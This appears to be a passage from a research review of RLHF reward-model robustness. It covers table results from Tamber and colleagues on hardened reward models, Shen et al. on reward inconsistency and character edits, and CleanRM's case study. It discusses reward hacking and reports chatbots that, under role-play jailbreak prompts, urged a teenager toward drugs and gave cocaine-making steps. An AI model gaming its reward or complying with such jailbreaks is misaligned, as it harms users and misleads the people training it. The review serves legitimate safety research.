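Tamber and colleagues tested whether reward models trained to resist edits also produce better chatbots. They trained Llama chatbots with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using either an undefended reward model or one hardened with their combined training. They then used Gemini 3 Flash to compare the 8-billion-parameter chatbots' answers to 1,774 prompts, presenting each pair in both orders.

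| Chatbot A | Chatbot B | β | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended reward model | No RLHF | 0.01 | 55.5% | 5.3% | 39.2% |
| Undefended reward model | No RLHF | 0.02 | 52.5% | 7.3% | 40.3% |
| Hardened reward model | No RLHF | 0.01 | 57.5% | 4.1% | 38.4% |
| Hardened reward model | No RLHF | 0.02 | 55.4% | 7.2% | 37.4% |
| Hardened reward model | Undefended reward model | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
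| Hardened reward model | Undefended reward model | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |

The hardened reward model gave a small but statistically significant improvement. Excluding ties, its chatbot won about 52% of the comparisons at β = 0.01 and 54% at β = 0.02. It also stayed closer to the starting model, as measured by KL divergence per token. More heavily hardened reward models lowered the divergence further, but the judge did not clearly prefer the resulting chatbots to those from medium-strength training.

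Tamber and colleagues interpret the results as a reduction in reward hacking. This is plausible because the chatbot improved more while changing less. However, a weaker penalty should make reward hacking easier, so we might expect hardening to help more at β = 0.01. Its advantage was instead slightly larger at β = 0.02. This difference is too small to be strong evidence, but hardening may also have made the reward model more useful in other ways.

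The comparison in the first two rows may be just as important. The chatbot trained with the undefended 8-billion-parameter reward model was clearly better than the one without RLHF, even though a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained in the same way, also without a defense, flipped in more than 93% of swap searches. A high flip rate is therefore a poor predictor of whether a training run of this length will fail.

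The judge assessed overall quality, so the experiment did not measure harm separately. A chatbot's win rate might rise because it became clearer and more thorough, even if it also became slightly more willing to help with burglaries. To detect that change, someone would have to give harmful requests to both chatbots and count how often each complied.

An earlier experiment by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), reported in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, has the same limitation. It tested whether reward models could tell which of two similar questions a response answered, such as which colors are primary when mixing paint and which are primary when mixing light. Standard 7-billion-parameter models were correct about 54% of the time, compared with 83% for people. When a chatbot was trained against a reward model that had additional training on such examples, people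 rated its answers to technical questions as more useful (57.8% versus 50.9%). Ratings for relevance and factual accuracy hardly changed.

Shen and colleagues also attacked reward models with character and word edits and found all of them vulnerable, though larger ones were less so. But they did not train a chatbot with a reward model hardened against those attacks. Their RLHF result shows that better reward models can make chatbots more useful, but it provides little evidence about edits or safety.

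### Whether unsafe answers have become more common

Apart from experiments that deliberately poisoned the training data, the nearest published case is *CleanRM* (2026), which trained reward models on preference data with many wrong labels and then used GRPO to train chatbots against them. In its case study, the prompts told the chatbots to play characters without morals. Chatbots trained with a standard reward model, or with any of four existing methods for handling noisy labels, complied with harmful requests. One wrote messages urging a teenager to try drugs, and another gave steps for making cocaine. The chatbot trained with CleanRM's corrected reward model refused and suggested harmless alternatives.

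The paper's explanation is that the noisy reward models gave inflated scores to harmful answers under these jailbreak prompts, and GRPO then trained the chatbots to give such answers. If so, errors in a reward model can make a chatbot less safe. But the errors came from mislabeled training pairs, not from small edits to a response. The case study also consists of selected examples, so it doesn't show how often each chatbot complied.

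Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this matters for the leading companies' chatbots. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, developers can use a program to verify the result, and GRPO was originally designed for such tasks. Developers have no such check for open-ended writing or for the decision whether to refuse a request. Learned reward models remain one way to score those responses, and *Nemotron-Cascade* describes a 72-billion-parameter one that a large developer used in 2025. OpenAI's account of the goblins shows that the company still rewarded style in training in 2026, but it does not explain how the company rewards refusals.
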